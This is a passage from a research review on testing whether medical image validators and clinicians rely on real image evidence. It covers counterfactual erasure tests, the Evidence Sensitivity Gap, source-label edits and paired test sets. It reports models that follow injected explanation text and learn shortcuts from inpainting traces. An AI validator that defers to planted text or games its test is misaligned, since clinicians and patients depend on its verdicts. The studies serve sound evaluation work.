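None of the 300 tests is medical, and the method would need stricter checks for X-rays. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the target region and less than 30% of the rest of the image changed. On a chest X-ray, changing 29% of the rest could easily alter the heart's outline or the opposite lung. A radiologist would also have to confirm that the edited film could belong to a real patient, because sharpening a costophrenic angle while leaving a large effusion above it would make no anatomical sense.

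### When an unchanged answer is right

All of these tests face the objection that a good reader often has more evidence than necessary. If a film shows a blunted angle, a curved upper edge and a hidden diaphragm, a radiologist who can't see the angle will still report an effusion. A model that does the same may have used the angle when it was visible.

In 2025, Ding and colleagues expected a change to a cited feature to change the output. But the 2026 version accepts the same answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation doesn't cite the removed feature. For the effusion, a model could still answer "yes" after the editor sharpens the angle, as long as it cites the curved edge and the diaphragm instead.

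This is a better rule, but it checks only whether the explanation fits the image. A model could pass by describing each film accurately while basing its "yes" on something else. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that the tested edits revealed no inconsistency, not how the model reached its answer.

Covering regions in combination is more informative than covering them one at a time. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98 and could have relied on either the angle or the curved edge. Covering either one lowers the probability only to 0.97 (a ratio of 0.99), but covering both lowers it to 0.20 (a ratio of 0.20). Testing only single regions would make both seem unimportant, although together they account for most of the model's confidence.

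MedFocus's four left-right pairs are only the most obvious combinations. With 11 regions there are 55 possible pairs, still a manageable number of runs for one disputed claim. Covering two regions hides more of the film than covering one, so the result needs to be compared with results from other pairs of about the same size.

A researcher could also test whether a region is sufficient by keeping the left costophrenic angle, repainting the rest of the film to look normal, and checking whether the model still answers "yes". If it does, the angle can support the answer without the other signs. A sufficiency test doesn't show how much the region contributed to the answer on the original film.

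If covering a cited sign does not change the model's output, a validator should record "no effect found" and list the regions and combinations it tried, rather than report that the model did not use the sign. If the model still answers "yes" with the same confidence when every plausible sign of an effusion is covered at once, redundant evidence is no longer a good explanation. The most likely remaining causes are a shortcut elsewhere in the film or the wording of the question.

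## Testing whether the validator reads the image or agrees with the claim

A validator receives an image and a claim, such as "there is a left pleural effusion", and has to find the evidence. The claim's wording already suggests that there is an effusion. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, points out that medical question sets mostly ask about findings that are present, which rewards models for answering "yes".

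A validator that agrees with every claim is hard to detect when the tools are usually right. If 80% of their claims are true, it is right 80% of the time but never catches an error. On accuracy alone, it would beat a validator that reads the image and is right 75% of the time. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change one thing (the claim, its stated source or the image) and keep the rest the same.

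### The same text from different sources

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, changed the stated source. They tested two small models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on closed questions, mostly yes-or-no, from VQA-RAD. The test had three steps:

1. The model answered a question about an image and explained its reasoning.
2. GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in the explanation so that it implied a different answer. An enlarged heart might become a normal one, for example.
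3. The model answered again, with both the image and the edited explanation in front of it.

The same edited text appeared under one of four labels each time. The table shows how often the edit changed the model's answer.

| Label on the edited text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| "Evidence" | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| "A senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| "A medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |
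| "Your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |

MedGemma changed its answer more than 40% of the time under every label. It followed the student slightly less often than the senior radiologist, and the difference was statistically significant. LLaVA-Med followed the two about equally often.

LLaVA-Med changed its answers most often when the text was labelled only "Evidence", with no named source. Text attributed to either person changed answers 11 to 13 percentage points less often, so the "own earlier finding" label does not explain all of the variation, although Bhowal and colleagues attribute all of it to that label. An agent that passes tool outputs to its validator under a heading like "Evidence" may make agreement more likely.

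The image did little to stop the edit from changing the models' answers. In another condition, the models were instructed to base their answers only on the evidence text, and the edit changed 55.9% of MedGemma's answers and 36.3% of LLaVA-Med's. Replacing the image with a plain grey one raised these figures to 68.3% and 38.7%, so the real image had prevented changes to about 12% of MedGemma's answers and 2% of LLaVA-Med's.

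Some of the original explanations were wrong, so the edits sometimes helped. Under the same instruction, they corrected 46 of MedGemma's answers but made 172 correct ones wrong, and its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 47.6%.

Bhowal and colleagues also placed the edited text in the model's own output, so that the model continued from it as if it had written it. LLaVA-Med then gave the answer the text implied 73.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it received the same text as evidence. For MedGemma the figures were 61.6% and 55.9%. They conclude that both models' answers usually depend on their stated reasoning.

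This is reassuring for a validator that lists its evidence before giving a verdict, since the verdict probably follows from the list. But the verdict would follow just as well from an invented sign, so a validator that never used the film can still give a verdict that agrees with its evidence list.

Edits that changed the side of the body in the text had the least effect. When the text came as evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer on only 1 of 29 such edits and MedGemma on 10 of 38. The models may have taken the side from the image, but models often confuse left and right when they draw boxes, so these two may instead have ignored the word. A validator with the same weakness could accept "right pleural effusion" on a film that shows fluid on the left.

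These results come from two small models and one dataset, and no clinician checked the edits.

### Blank, shuffled and swapped images

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* keeps the question the same and changes the image instead. It replaces the image with plain grey, divides it into small squares and shuffles them, removes it, or swaps it for a similar-looking one. It also introduces CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to change its answer when the image changes. The table shows accuracy on 400 questions from four medical question sets.

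| Model | Real image | Grey | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% |
| Same model, rewarded for correct answers on medical images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% |

The middle row shows the risk of training a validator on correct answers alone. Training raised accuracy by 2 points with the image and by 20 points without it, leaving the trained model only 4 points more accurate with the image than without it.

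CORAL's training adds a second reward:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer changes when the image is swapped

The swapped image is the most similar one available with a different recorded answer, but the paper doesn't say whether the two answers belong to the same question. Some pairs have the maximum similarity score, so they may be the same picture with two different questions. If so, the model should keep its answer after the swap, but the training rewards it for changing the answer.

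CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the model it started from, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 12.5 points. Its training and test questions came from overlapping sources, which may explain part of the gain. The evidence that it uses images more is mixed. It was wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one 6.0% of the time, down from 14.0% for the original model. But a model that ignored images would score 0% on this measure, because its answer would never change. CORAL gave the same answer to the real and shuffled images 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. The paper describes this result as unfavourable.

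The paper also reports that swapping in a similar image lowered other models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may barely distinguish one scan from another, or the correct answer may often have been the same for both scans.

Tests that change the whole image are easy to run, and a validator that fails them is not reading the film. Passing them is much weaker evidence that it does, because a grey or scrambled film is easy to notice. Gurram added a version of CORAL's training signal to a different model and found no clear benefit. That model could already tell the swapped images apart easily, so it learned almost nothing about small findings from the extra signal.

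### Erasing the finding and leaving the rest

Gurram's Counterfactual Evidence Framework, from November 2026, changes only the finding in an image. It starts with images on which experts have outlined a lesion (here, any abnormality). An inpainting program repaints part of each image, and the model answers the same question about each version.

| View | What changes | Correct response to "Is there a lesion?" |
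|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Yes |
| Erased | The program repaints the lesion to look like normal tissue | No |
| Control edit | The program repaints an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact | Yes |
| Ring control | The program repaints a ring just outside the lesion and leaves the lesion intact | Yes |
| Lesion-free image | Nothing; the image never had a lesion | No |
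| Degraded | The image is badly blurred, noisy or of the wrong body part | Ask for a usable image |

Repainting leaves traces, so without control edits a model could do very well on the erased views by learning that any edited image has no lesion. Gurram tested this by training one model on erased views without control edits. When an unfamiliar program repainted a different part of the image, the model reported 43.2% of the lesions that were still there as absent. Adding control edits to the training lowered this to 16.0%, although the full training recipe, which also included artificially inserted lesions, gave 23.2%.

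A model could learn a narrower shortcut, treating an edit near the place in question as a sign that the lesion is gone. The ring control tests for this. A model may also have learned to recognize one inpainting program's repairs, so the framework uses two programs that are not used in training, TELEA and Stable Diffusion.

Gurram ran the ring test on 143 lesions that the trained model had found in the original images. With the familiar program, the model denied 4.2% of them after a control edit, 7.7% after a ring edit, 19.6% after half the lesion was removed and 86.7% after all of it was removed, as would be expected if the model reads the lesion.

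With TELEA, the denial rate after a ring edit rose to 20.3%, enough to trigger the warning criterion Gurram had set in advance. A later comparison with the untrained model suggested that the trained model was reacting to unfamiliar edits anywhere, not just those near the lesion. Whatever the explanation, most of the problem was in chest X-rays, and the model was not reliable on them after edits. Among findings that both models had found in the original images, the trained model denied 12 of 17 intact chest X-ray findings after a TELEA ring edit, compared with 2 of 91 for the other image types combined.

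### The Evidence Sensitivity Gap

The framework's main measure is the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG). It compares how often a model denies the finding or defers to a clinician on the two kinds of edited image:

ESG = share of erased views denied or deferred − share of control views denied or deferred

Suppose a validator denies or defers on 55 of 100 erased views and 15 of 100 control views. Its ESG is 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. A developer then makes it more cautious, and the figures rise to 70 and 30. False claims on erased views fall from 45 to 30, but the validator also fails to confirm 30 visible lesions instead of 15, so its ESG is still 0.40.

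A validator that always agrees has an ESG of 0, as does one that always denies, because each denies or defers at the same rate on erased and control views. If erased views are the negatives and control views the positives, ESG equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a common summary of a diagnostic test's performance.

ESG depends on the validator's threshold, so two validators with equally good scores can have different gaps. Gurram therefore also reports AUROC for some comparisons. ESG also falls when a model can't detect the lesion, because it then rejects the finding on both views. A low ESG can therefore result from missing the lesion as well as from agreeing with the question.

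### Why deferral can't create evidence

Deferring more often can make an agent safer, but it can't help the agent tell erased lesions from intact ones better than its signals allow. Gurram proves this for any rule that decides from a fixed set of signals, such as a model's answers, its confidence or the outputs of several agents. The limit is the total variation distance between the signal distributions on erased and control views. When the signal has only a few levels, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each level's frequency on erased views and its frequency on control views.

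Suppose a validator rates each claim High, Medium or Low, with these invented results for 100 views of each kind:

| Rating | Erased views | Control views | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Medium | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Low | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The distance is (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.30. Deferring only Low ratings gives an ESG of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Deferring both Medium and Low ratings gives 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, which equals the distance and is the highest ESG any rule based on these ratings can reach.

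Gurram trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of an untrained model and estimated that rules based on these activations could reach a gap of at least 0.55 between erased and ring-edited views. In the 54 cases where the model gave usable answers to both views, the gap in its answers was only 0.02. The activations evidently distinguished most of the erased lesions from the intact ones, but the answers hardly did. After training, the gap in the answers rose to 0.65, about as high as the estimate from the trained model's activations.

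Gurram also screened 270 rules for combining outputs and deciding when to defer. Of the 128 that used stored outputs, 19 passed on one half of the validation data, but none passed again on the other half. The other 142 added new evidence, such as cropped images and a second model's answers, and none passed even on the first half. The ceiling doesn't rule out an improvement from new evidence, so the failure of these 142 rules applies only to the particular additions tested.

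The scoring scheme can make deferral look like progress. It gives a model 1 point for correctly denying an erased lesion, half a point for deferring and −2 points for claiming the lesion is present. Under the full scheme, a system that defers on every image averages 0.11 points, which is higher than the averages of four of the six open models Gurram tested.

### How the models did

The main test has 219 images with lesions and 288 without. They cover colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, brain MRI, and a mix of CT and MRI scans from SLAKE. Gurram tested nine leading commercial models and MedScope-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on erased and control views. The table shows a selection. "Intact lesions" covers both original images and control edits.

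| Model | Correct on intact lesions | Claimed erased lesions | Claimed lesions on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (MedScope-4B before training) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
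| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.4% | 5.5% | 24.7% | 0.146 |

All nine commercial models claimed between 41.1% and 61.6% of the erased findings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B claimed the fewest of any model, so a benchmark that counted only false claims on erased images would have ranked it first, but it was correct on only 14.4% of intact lesions.

Three of the commercial models still reported between 36.8% and 66.2% of the erased lesions as present when Gurram changed their prompts or settings. The tests covered 150 of the cases and used a cautious prompt, worked examples, more reasoning or a plain prompt without tools. Two of the models also ran with higher image resolution.

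MedScope-4B's advantage came mostly from the edited views in its training. In the first training stage, ESG averaged 0.741 over three runs with these views and 0.279 without them. Replacing them with ordinary lesion-free images, while keeping "absent" the correct answer equally often, gave only 0.215, so the model had learned more than to answer "absent" frequently.

MedScope-4B still has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on images from the same five sources and on erasures made by the same program. When the two unfamiliar programs made the erasures, its ESG on 125 cases was 0.664 and 0.640, still higher than those of the three commercial models tested. But on a later set from four other sources, it scored 0.393, lower than Gemini 4 Argon's 0.435.

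### Adding more agents

Multi-agent checking did not improve discrimination either. Gurram built a system with five parts: an ordinary reader, a reader that does not receive the question, a lesion segmenter, a verifier, and an arbiter that makes the final decision. The verifier erases the region the ordinary reader cited and reruns the question.

The verifier worked well when it had a region to test. About 80% of claims disappeared after it erased the cited box, and about 95% remained after a control edit. But the ordinary reader drew a box on only 20 of the 219 erased views where it could have made a false claim, so the verifier usually had nothing to erase. Removing parts one at a time showed that only the segmenter helped.

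The second version of the system had the best overall score on the main test, partly because its verifier used the same inpainting program that was used on the test images. With unfamiliar programs, its ESG was 0.002 lower than the comparison model's, and its false claims on erased lesions rose by 6.1 points. The first version became so cautious that its share of correct answers on intact lesions from other hospitals fell from 76.9% to 51.3%.

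Gurram concludes that every apparent improvement across 12 alternative training methods and systems, including these two, came from moving the threshold. That fits most of the results, but some tests were too small to rule out modest gains. For example, one way of adapting the image encoder raised ESG by 0.061, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.134.

### What physicians saw in the erased images

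The 41% to 62% figure overstates how often the models ignored the image, because many of the erased images may still have shown the finding. Two trainee physicians, one in internal medicine and one in radiology, each read 128 images without knowing which had been edited. They could barely tell edited images from unedited ones, so the edits looked natural. But they reported the finding on 35 of 64 reads of erased images (54.7%), above the 10% limit Gurram had set in advance.

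The physicians also reported the finding on 23 of 64 reads of lesion-free images (36%). Some of their positive reads were therefore probably false alarms or responses to other abnormalities. Some questions asked only whether there was "an abnormality", so "yes" could still be correct after one lesion was erased if another remained.

The physicians answered "no" or "cannot tell" on 29 of 64 erased reads and 6 of 64 control reads. This gives them an ESG of 0.36, within the commercial models' range of 0.269 to 0.470. The figures aren't directly comparable because the physicians read a smaller sample with a smaller share of colonoscopy images. Still, a gap of 0.36 doesn't prove that a reader ignored the image.

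The models' results on lesion-free images also suggest that they do not simply agree with the question. Gemini 4 Argon reported a lesion in 41.1% of cases where the lesion had been erased, but in only 9.0% of cases where the image never had one. If it had simply agreed, the two rates should have been much closer. Leftover signs around the erased lesion could explain some of the difference.

MedScope-4B's low rate is also hard to interpret because its training labelled every erased image "absent", including any that still showed signs of disease. In 13 test images, most of the physicians judged that the finding remained, but the model claimed it in only 4. It may have learned to disregard evidence that a physician would use.

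The colonoscopy results are the best evidence that models agree with the question rather than read the image. Physicians reported a polyp on 3 of 12 reads of erasedColonoscopy images and 2 of 12 reads of lesion-free ones, so the erasures seem to have worked. In the full test, the commercial models together still reported 45% of the 83 erased polyps, while MedScope-4B reported 1%. For chest X-rays, physicians reported a finding on 9 of 12 erased reads and 7 of 12 lesion-free reads, so those results are too unclear to support the same conclusion.

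### The missed pneumothoraxes

MedScope-4B missed all 48 pneumothoraxes (collapsed lungs) in an external test, answering "no" each time with a probability of nearly 1. A validator that did this would confidently reject every correct report of pneumothorax. Its low false-positive rate would not reveal the failure, because a model that never reports pneumothorax has no false positives for it.

The training data probably explain much of the failure. Only 54 of about 7,000 chest X-ray views in the first training stage mentioned pneumothorax, and the correct answer for 80% of those was "no". Only four images had a pneumothorax. The model still detected some pneumothoraxes after the first two stages (40% on films at their original resolution) but none after the third. The validation set had no pneumothoraxes, so it could not reveal the loss.

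Gurram later added 300 patients from the external collection to every training stage, half of them with a pneumothorax. The new model found 53 of 100 pneumothoraxes in other patients and falsely reported a pneumothorax in 5 of 100 patients without one. It still missed almost half of the pneumothoraxes, and the large improvement comes from a single training run designed after the failure.

The study is a preprint by one author. Its unusual strengths include test criteria published before the experiments and public outputs for each image. But the two readers had only one year of training each, and they didn't check the Stable Diffusion erasures. A study with fully qualified radiologists and endoscopists is in progress. Until its results are available, the framework is more convincing as a way to design tests than as a ranking of models.

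### A verifier that ignores one of its inputs

A validator can also ignore one input while reading another well. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) shows how paired tests reveal this. Its method, BRACE (Building Report And Citation Examples), checks only text. The verifier receives a statement about a patient, the patient's radiology report and a cited passage from a reference work. It should accept the statement only if the report agrees with it and the passage supports it.

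Take the statement "cardiomegaly is absent". The report has to describe a heart of normal size, and the passage has to say something that supports the absence of cardiomegaly. BRACE uses two kinds of pair to test these requirements separately:

- **Patient pairs** have the same statement and passage but different reports. One report agrees with the statement and the other contradicts it.
- **Evidence pairs** have the same statement and report but different passages. One passage supports the statement and the other doesn't.

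The verifier gets a pair right if it scores the valid example higher, and a tie counts as half. A verifier that never reads the report gives both members of every patient pair the same score, so its accuracy on these pairs is exactly 0.5.

A validator with this failure can still score well on an ordinary test. A simple word-frequency model that never received the report had an AUROC of 0.966 on the main test, higher than any of the five untrained large language models or seven public verifiers. The test had 1,109 valid examples, 845 that the report contradicted and 2,402 with an unsupportive passage. A model that judged the passages perfectly but ignored the reports would score the contradicted examples the same as the valid ones and the unsupportive ones lower, for an AUROC of 0.87. The word-frequency model probably exceeded that by learning which statements were usually true, since 952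 of the 1,201 findings in the test were present.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then trained verifiers with and without contradicted examples. They set each verifier's threshold to accept 90% of valid test examples, then gave each verifier 472 AI-written statements that contradicted the patient's report. Verifiers trained with the full method accepted an average of 23.9% of these statements. Those trained without contradicted examples accepted 83.0%, even though they passed the usual test of removing or replacing the passage.

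The untrained language models had the opposite weakness. They read the report about as well as the trained verifiers did, but they accepted 83.0% of statements that agreed with the report but had no support in the passage, compared with 16.9% for the trained verifiers. The two figures of 83.0% match by coincidence and describe different failures.

Good results on both kinds of pair don't rule out other problems. When given no passage, 8 of the 11 verifiers trained with the full method still accepted most statements that matched the report, because every training example had included a passage. The method also tests only whether each of seven findings is present or absent, not its side or severity. Its report labels agreed with two radiologists almost as often as the radiologists agreed with each other, but its passage labels were less reliable. Both radiologists confirmed about 75% of the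 supporting sentences that a language model had written for the training set, but only 19% of those in a small set taken from the reference work.

### A paired test set for an image validator

The same design would work for a validator that reads images, with the image replacing the report and the marked region replacing the cited passage. The table shows the pairs for the running case.

| What stays the same | What changes | Example | Failure it exposes |
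|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Claim | "Left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" on a film with fluid only on the left | The validator agrees with any claim |
| Claim | Image | "Left pleural effusion" on upright films of two patients, only one of whom has it | The validator judges the wording |
| Image and claim | Region | A box on the blunted left costophrenic angle, then a box of the same size on the sharp right one | The validator ignores the region |
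| Image, claim and region | Stated source | The same claim from "a classifier" and from "a senior radiologist" | The validator defers to the source |

The first kind of pair needs false claims that a tool could plausibly make. "Right pleural effusion" is a better test than "broken collarbone", which a validator could reject as unrelated to the visible abnormality. The pairs should also include negative claims, such as "no left pleural effusion". Otherwise, only the true claims would show that a validator had learned to reject everything.

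For the second kind, the two films should match in view, patient position and visible equipment. If the patients with effusions are all lying down and the others are all upright, the validator can succeed by recognising the position. Each claim should be true as often as it is false, so that its wording doesn't help predict the answer. A developer can check this by running a model that receives only the claim. Its AUROC should be about 0.5.

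Edited films can supplement real pairs, because each edited film differs from its original only in the finding. They need the same controls as Gurram's, and a radiologist should confirm that each erased finding is gone. That is difficult for a large effusion, which can also hide the diaphragm and shift the heart.

When the region is swapped, the test should record one verdict on the region and another on the claim. If the box moves to the angle on the right, the validator should report that the region no longer shows the sign, but it should not reject the claim, because the effusion is still visible elsewhere on the film. A test that recorded only one verdict would penalise a validator for responding correctly. Films without an effusion also need region pairs, with the box first on the sharp left angle and then on an irrelevant area, to test whether the validator can recognise refuting evidence.

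Developers should report both pair accuracy and the share of pairs in which the validator accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A validator that gives the true claim 0.95 and the false one 0.90 in every pair has perfect pair accuracy, but with a threshold of 0.80 it accepts every false claim. A validator that always agrees, always rejects or always defers scores 0 on the second measure. For source pairs, where both members should get the same verdict, the score is the share of pairs in which they do.

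The set also needs films that can neither confirm nor refute the claim, such as a supine film for a small effusion, where the correct verdict is "undetermined". A few blank images would show whether the validator reports evidence when the image contains none.

Results should be reported separately for each finding, with enough positive cases to reveal a complete failure. With 100 pairs for a finding, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. That margin is too wide to rank two similar validators, but easily narrow enough to detect one that never accepts a true claim of pneumothorax.

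## Showing the evidence to a clinician

When an agent defers a claim to a clinician, it usually shows a box or heatmap on the image with a few sentences of reasons. This works as a check if the clinician rejects more of the wrong claims and still accepts the right ones. If the AI is usually right, average accuracy can rise even though clinicians catch no more of its mistakes, so studies have to report results separately for correct and incorrect AI claims. The pilot study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have helped anyone notice bad advice.

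### What clinicians say and what they do

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians used or rated explanations. Most explanations were heatmaps or similar. The table shows how many studies measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed, none or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
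| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Practical usefulness | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Less uncritical acceptance of wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The last row matters most for checking claims, and it has by far the fewest studies. The row for diagnostic decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations. One of its positive results comes from Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), who had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on MRI scans. Accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the further increase with the heatmap was not statistically significant. Of the decisions that surgeons changed because of the heatmap, 31% changed for the worse.

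More detailed explanations can also be less useful to clinicians. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed support for diagnosing breast cancer, starting with a confidence score, then a map of the tumour, and then a more detailed map with confidence. Ud Din and colleagues report that the clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one, and found them harder to understand. Their trust did not change significantly.

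Asking clinicians whether an explanation helps is a poor substitute for measuring whether it does. In another reviewed study, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the AI's output. For the same reason, the radiologists' preference for CXRAgent's reports does not show that its evidence helped them catch errors.

The review rates about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because they involved few clinicians. It also says that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but it leaves out two large randomised experiments that deal directly with wrong advice.

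### A trial with a biased AI

The first experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

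Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

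| Model | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, accuracy was 2.3 points higher among participants who saw explanations (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial is therefore consistent with either a useful benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have recovered less than two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions.

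The explanations gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the model's bias. They highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood that the model had diagnosed pneumonia from bone density would have had good reason to ignore the diagnosis. But many of the participants may not have recognised what the heatmap showed, since reading X-rays is only part of their work.

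The same numbers can also be read more favourably to explanations. Without explanations, the AI would do more harm than good if more than about 20% of cases were of the biased kind, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20. With explanations, that threshold rises to 33%. This is probably the trial's best argument for explanations, but it depends on small differences that could be due to chance.

Specialists are not obviously less prone to over-relying on incorrect AI suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Ud Din and colleagues report that heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes, did not reduce this over-reliance.

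### Boxes compared with example films

The second experiment, in 2022, tested two kinds of explanation on 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId, which was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the region that had supposedly informed the advice, while the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

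| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Average time on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 19.0 seconds |
| Correct | Example film | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Example film | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the two explanations did not differ significantly, and about three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either. No group read the films without advice, or with advice but no explanation, so the experiment cannot show how many of those diagnoses would have been wrong without the advice, or whether either explanation was better than none.

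The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the advice. Boxes increased it for both correct and wrong advice. Physicians who quickly agreed with correct advice may have recognised the finding at once, but that can't explain quick agreement with wrong advice. Boxes may therefore encourage physicians to agree without checking. Physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so they may not have noticed the effect.

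Three radiologists prepared the boxes and example films by hand. The boxes were plausible, but they could not be faithful to a model's reasoning because there was no model.

### Why a sensible box can mislead

Suppose a tool reports a left pleural effusion and a grounding model draws a box around the left costophrenic angle. A clinician sees that this is where fluid would collect and accepts the claim. But the box would probably be in the same place if the angle were sharp, because the model can place it from the words "left pleural effusion" alone. The clinician has checked that the location fits the disease, but not that the angle is blunted.

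Such a box is weak evidence. Suppose it lands on the correct angle for 95% of true claims of effusion and 90% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which should raise a probability of effusion of 0.67 only to 0.68. A clinician who treats the box as moderately good evidence, with a ratio of 3, would raise the probability to 0.86. With the costs assumed earlier, that is high enough to report the effusion instead of investigating further.

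This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Neither randomised experiment recorded what the participants checked. In an eye-tracking study by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which is some indirect support. A better test would show clinicians the same wrong claim with no box, with a box on a normal structure in a sensible place, or with a box in an absurd place. If the account is right, clinicians should accept the claim most often when the box is in the sensible place.

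### When a marked region helps

There are still good reasons to mark regions. A chest X-ray is a large image, and a box saves the clinician from searching all of it for a small finding. A box can also reveal an error that isn't apparent from the text alone, such as when a report says "rib fracture" but the box is on the stomach.

The ChestAId results support the first part of this argument. Boxes had their largest advantage on a film with a rib fracture, which is easy to overlook. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw the box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw an example film. Across all eight films, boxes had a 7.5-point advantage when the advice was correct and a 2.5-point disadvantage when it was wrong. At those rates, boxes would lead to more correct diagnoses overall unless more than three-quarters of the advice was wrong.

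That calculation counts a missed error the same as any other wrong diagnosis. It also covers all of a tool's claims, while a clinician who works with a validator may see mainly the doubtful ones. A display that works well when 75% of claims are true needs a separate test on claims that the validator could not settle.

Whether a marked region exposes gross errors depends on the reader and the marking. A radiologist should notice a box on the wrong lung, but the biased-model trial suggests that a heatmap over bone often gives hospital clinicians little help. In a study of prostate MRI by Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), ten radiologists gave heatmaps low ratings for trust and usefulness, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023) had better results on the same kind of scan with interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, though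 with only seven readers.

Studies in clinical practice also disagree. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with heatmaps for suspected COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that a real-time system improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound at three centres. This may be partly because grading depends on a structure that the reader can see and judge.

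Marking is therefore most likely to help when the finding is small and has clear edges, the reader knows what it looks like, and any mistake by the tool is likely to be about location. It is riskier for a hazy or widespread finding, or for a disease with an obvious usual location.

### Evidence for both sides

No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians the signs for and against a claim about a medical image and then counted how many wrong claims they caught, though two studies of spinal fractures come close.

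In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested a system that shows clinicians a heatmap for each of two opposing diagnoses without recommending either. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays, first without the heatmaps and then with them. Accuracy on complex cases improved significantly among experienced readers (p = 0.045), and the reported overall increase was 0.24. Less experienced readers benefited less, possibly because comparing two maps took too much effort.

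A second look might have improved accuracy even without the heatmaps, and the study had no control for this. It also could not measure resistance to wrong advice, because the system gave none. Ud Din and colleagues count the study as one of the two positive results on safety, which seems premature. A direct comparison with a system that gives a single recommendation was still collecting data when its designers described it.

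The other positive result came from a system that showed 16 orthopaedists similar past cases, some with a fracture and some without. The orthopaedists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing these cases, and their accuracy then rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, a small but statistically significant gain. But these cases, like the similar films that RadAgents retrieves, are not evidence from the patient's own film.

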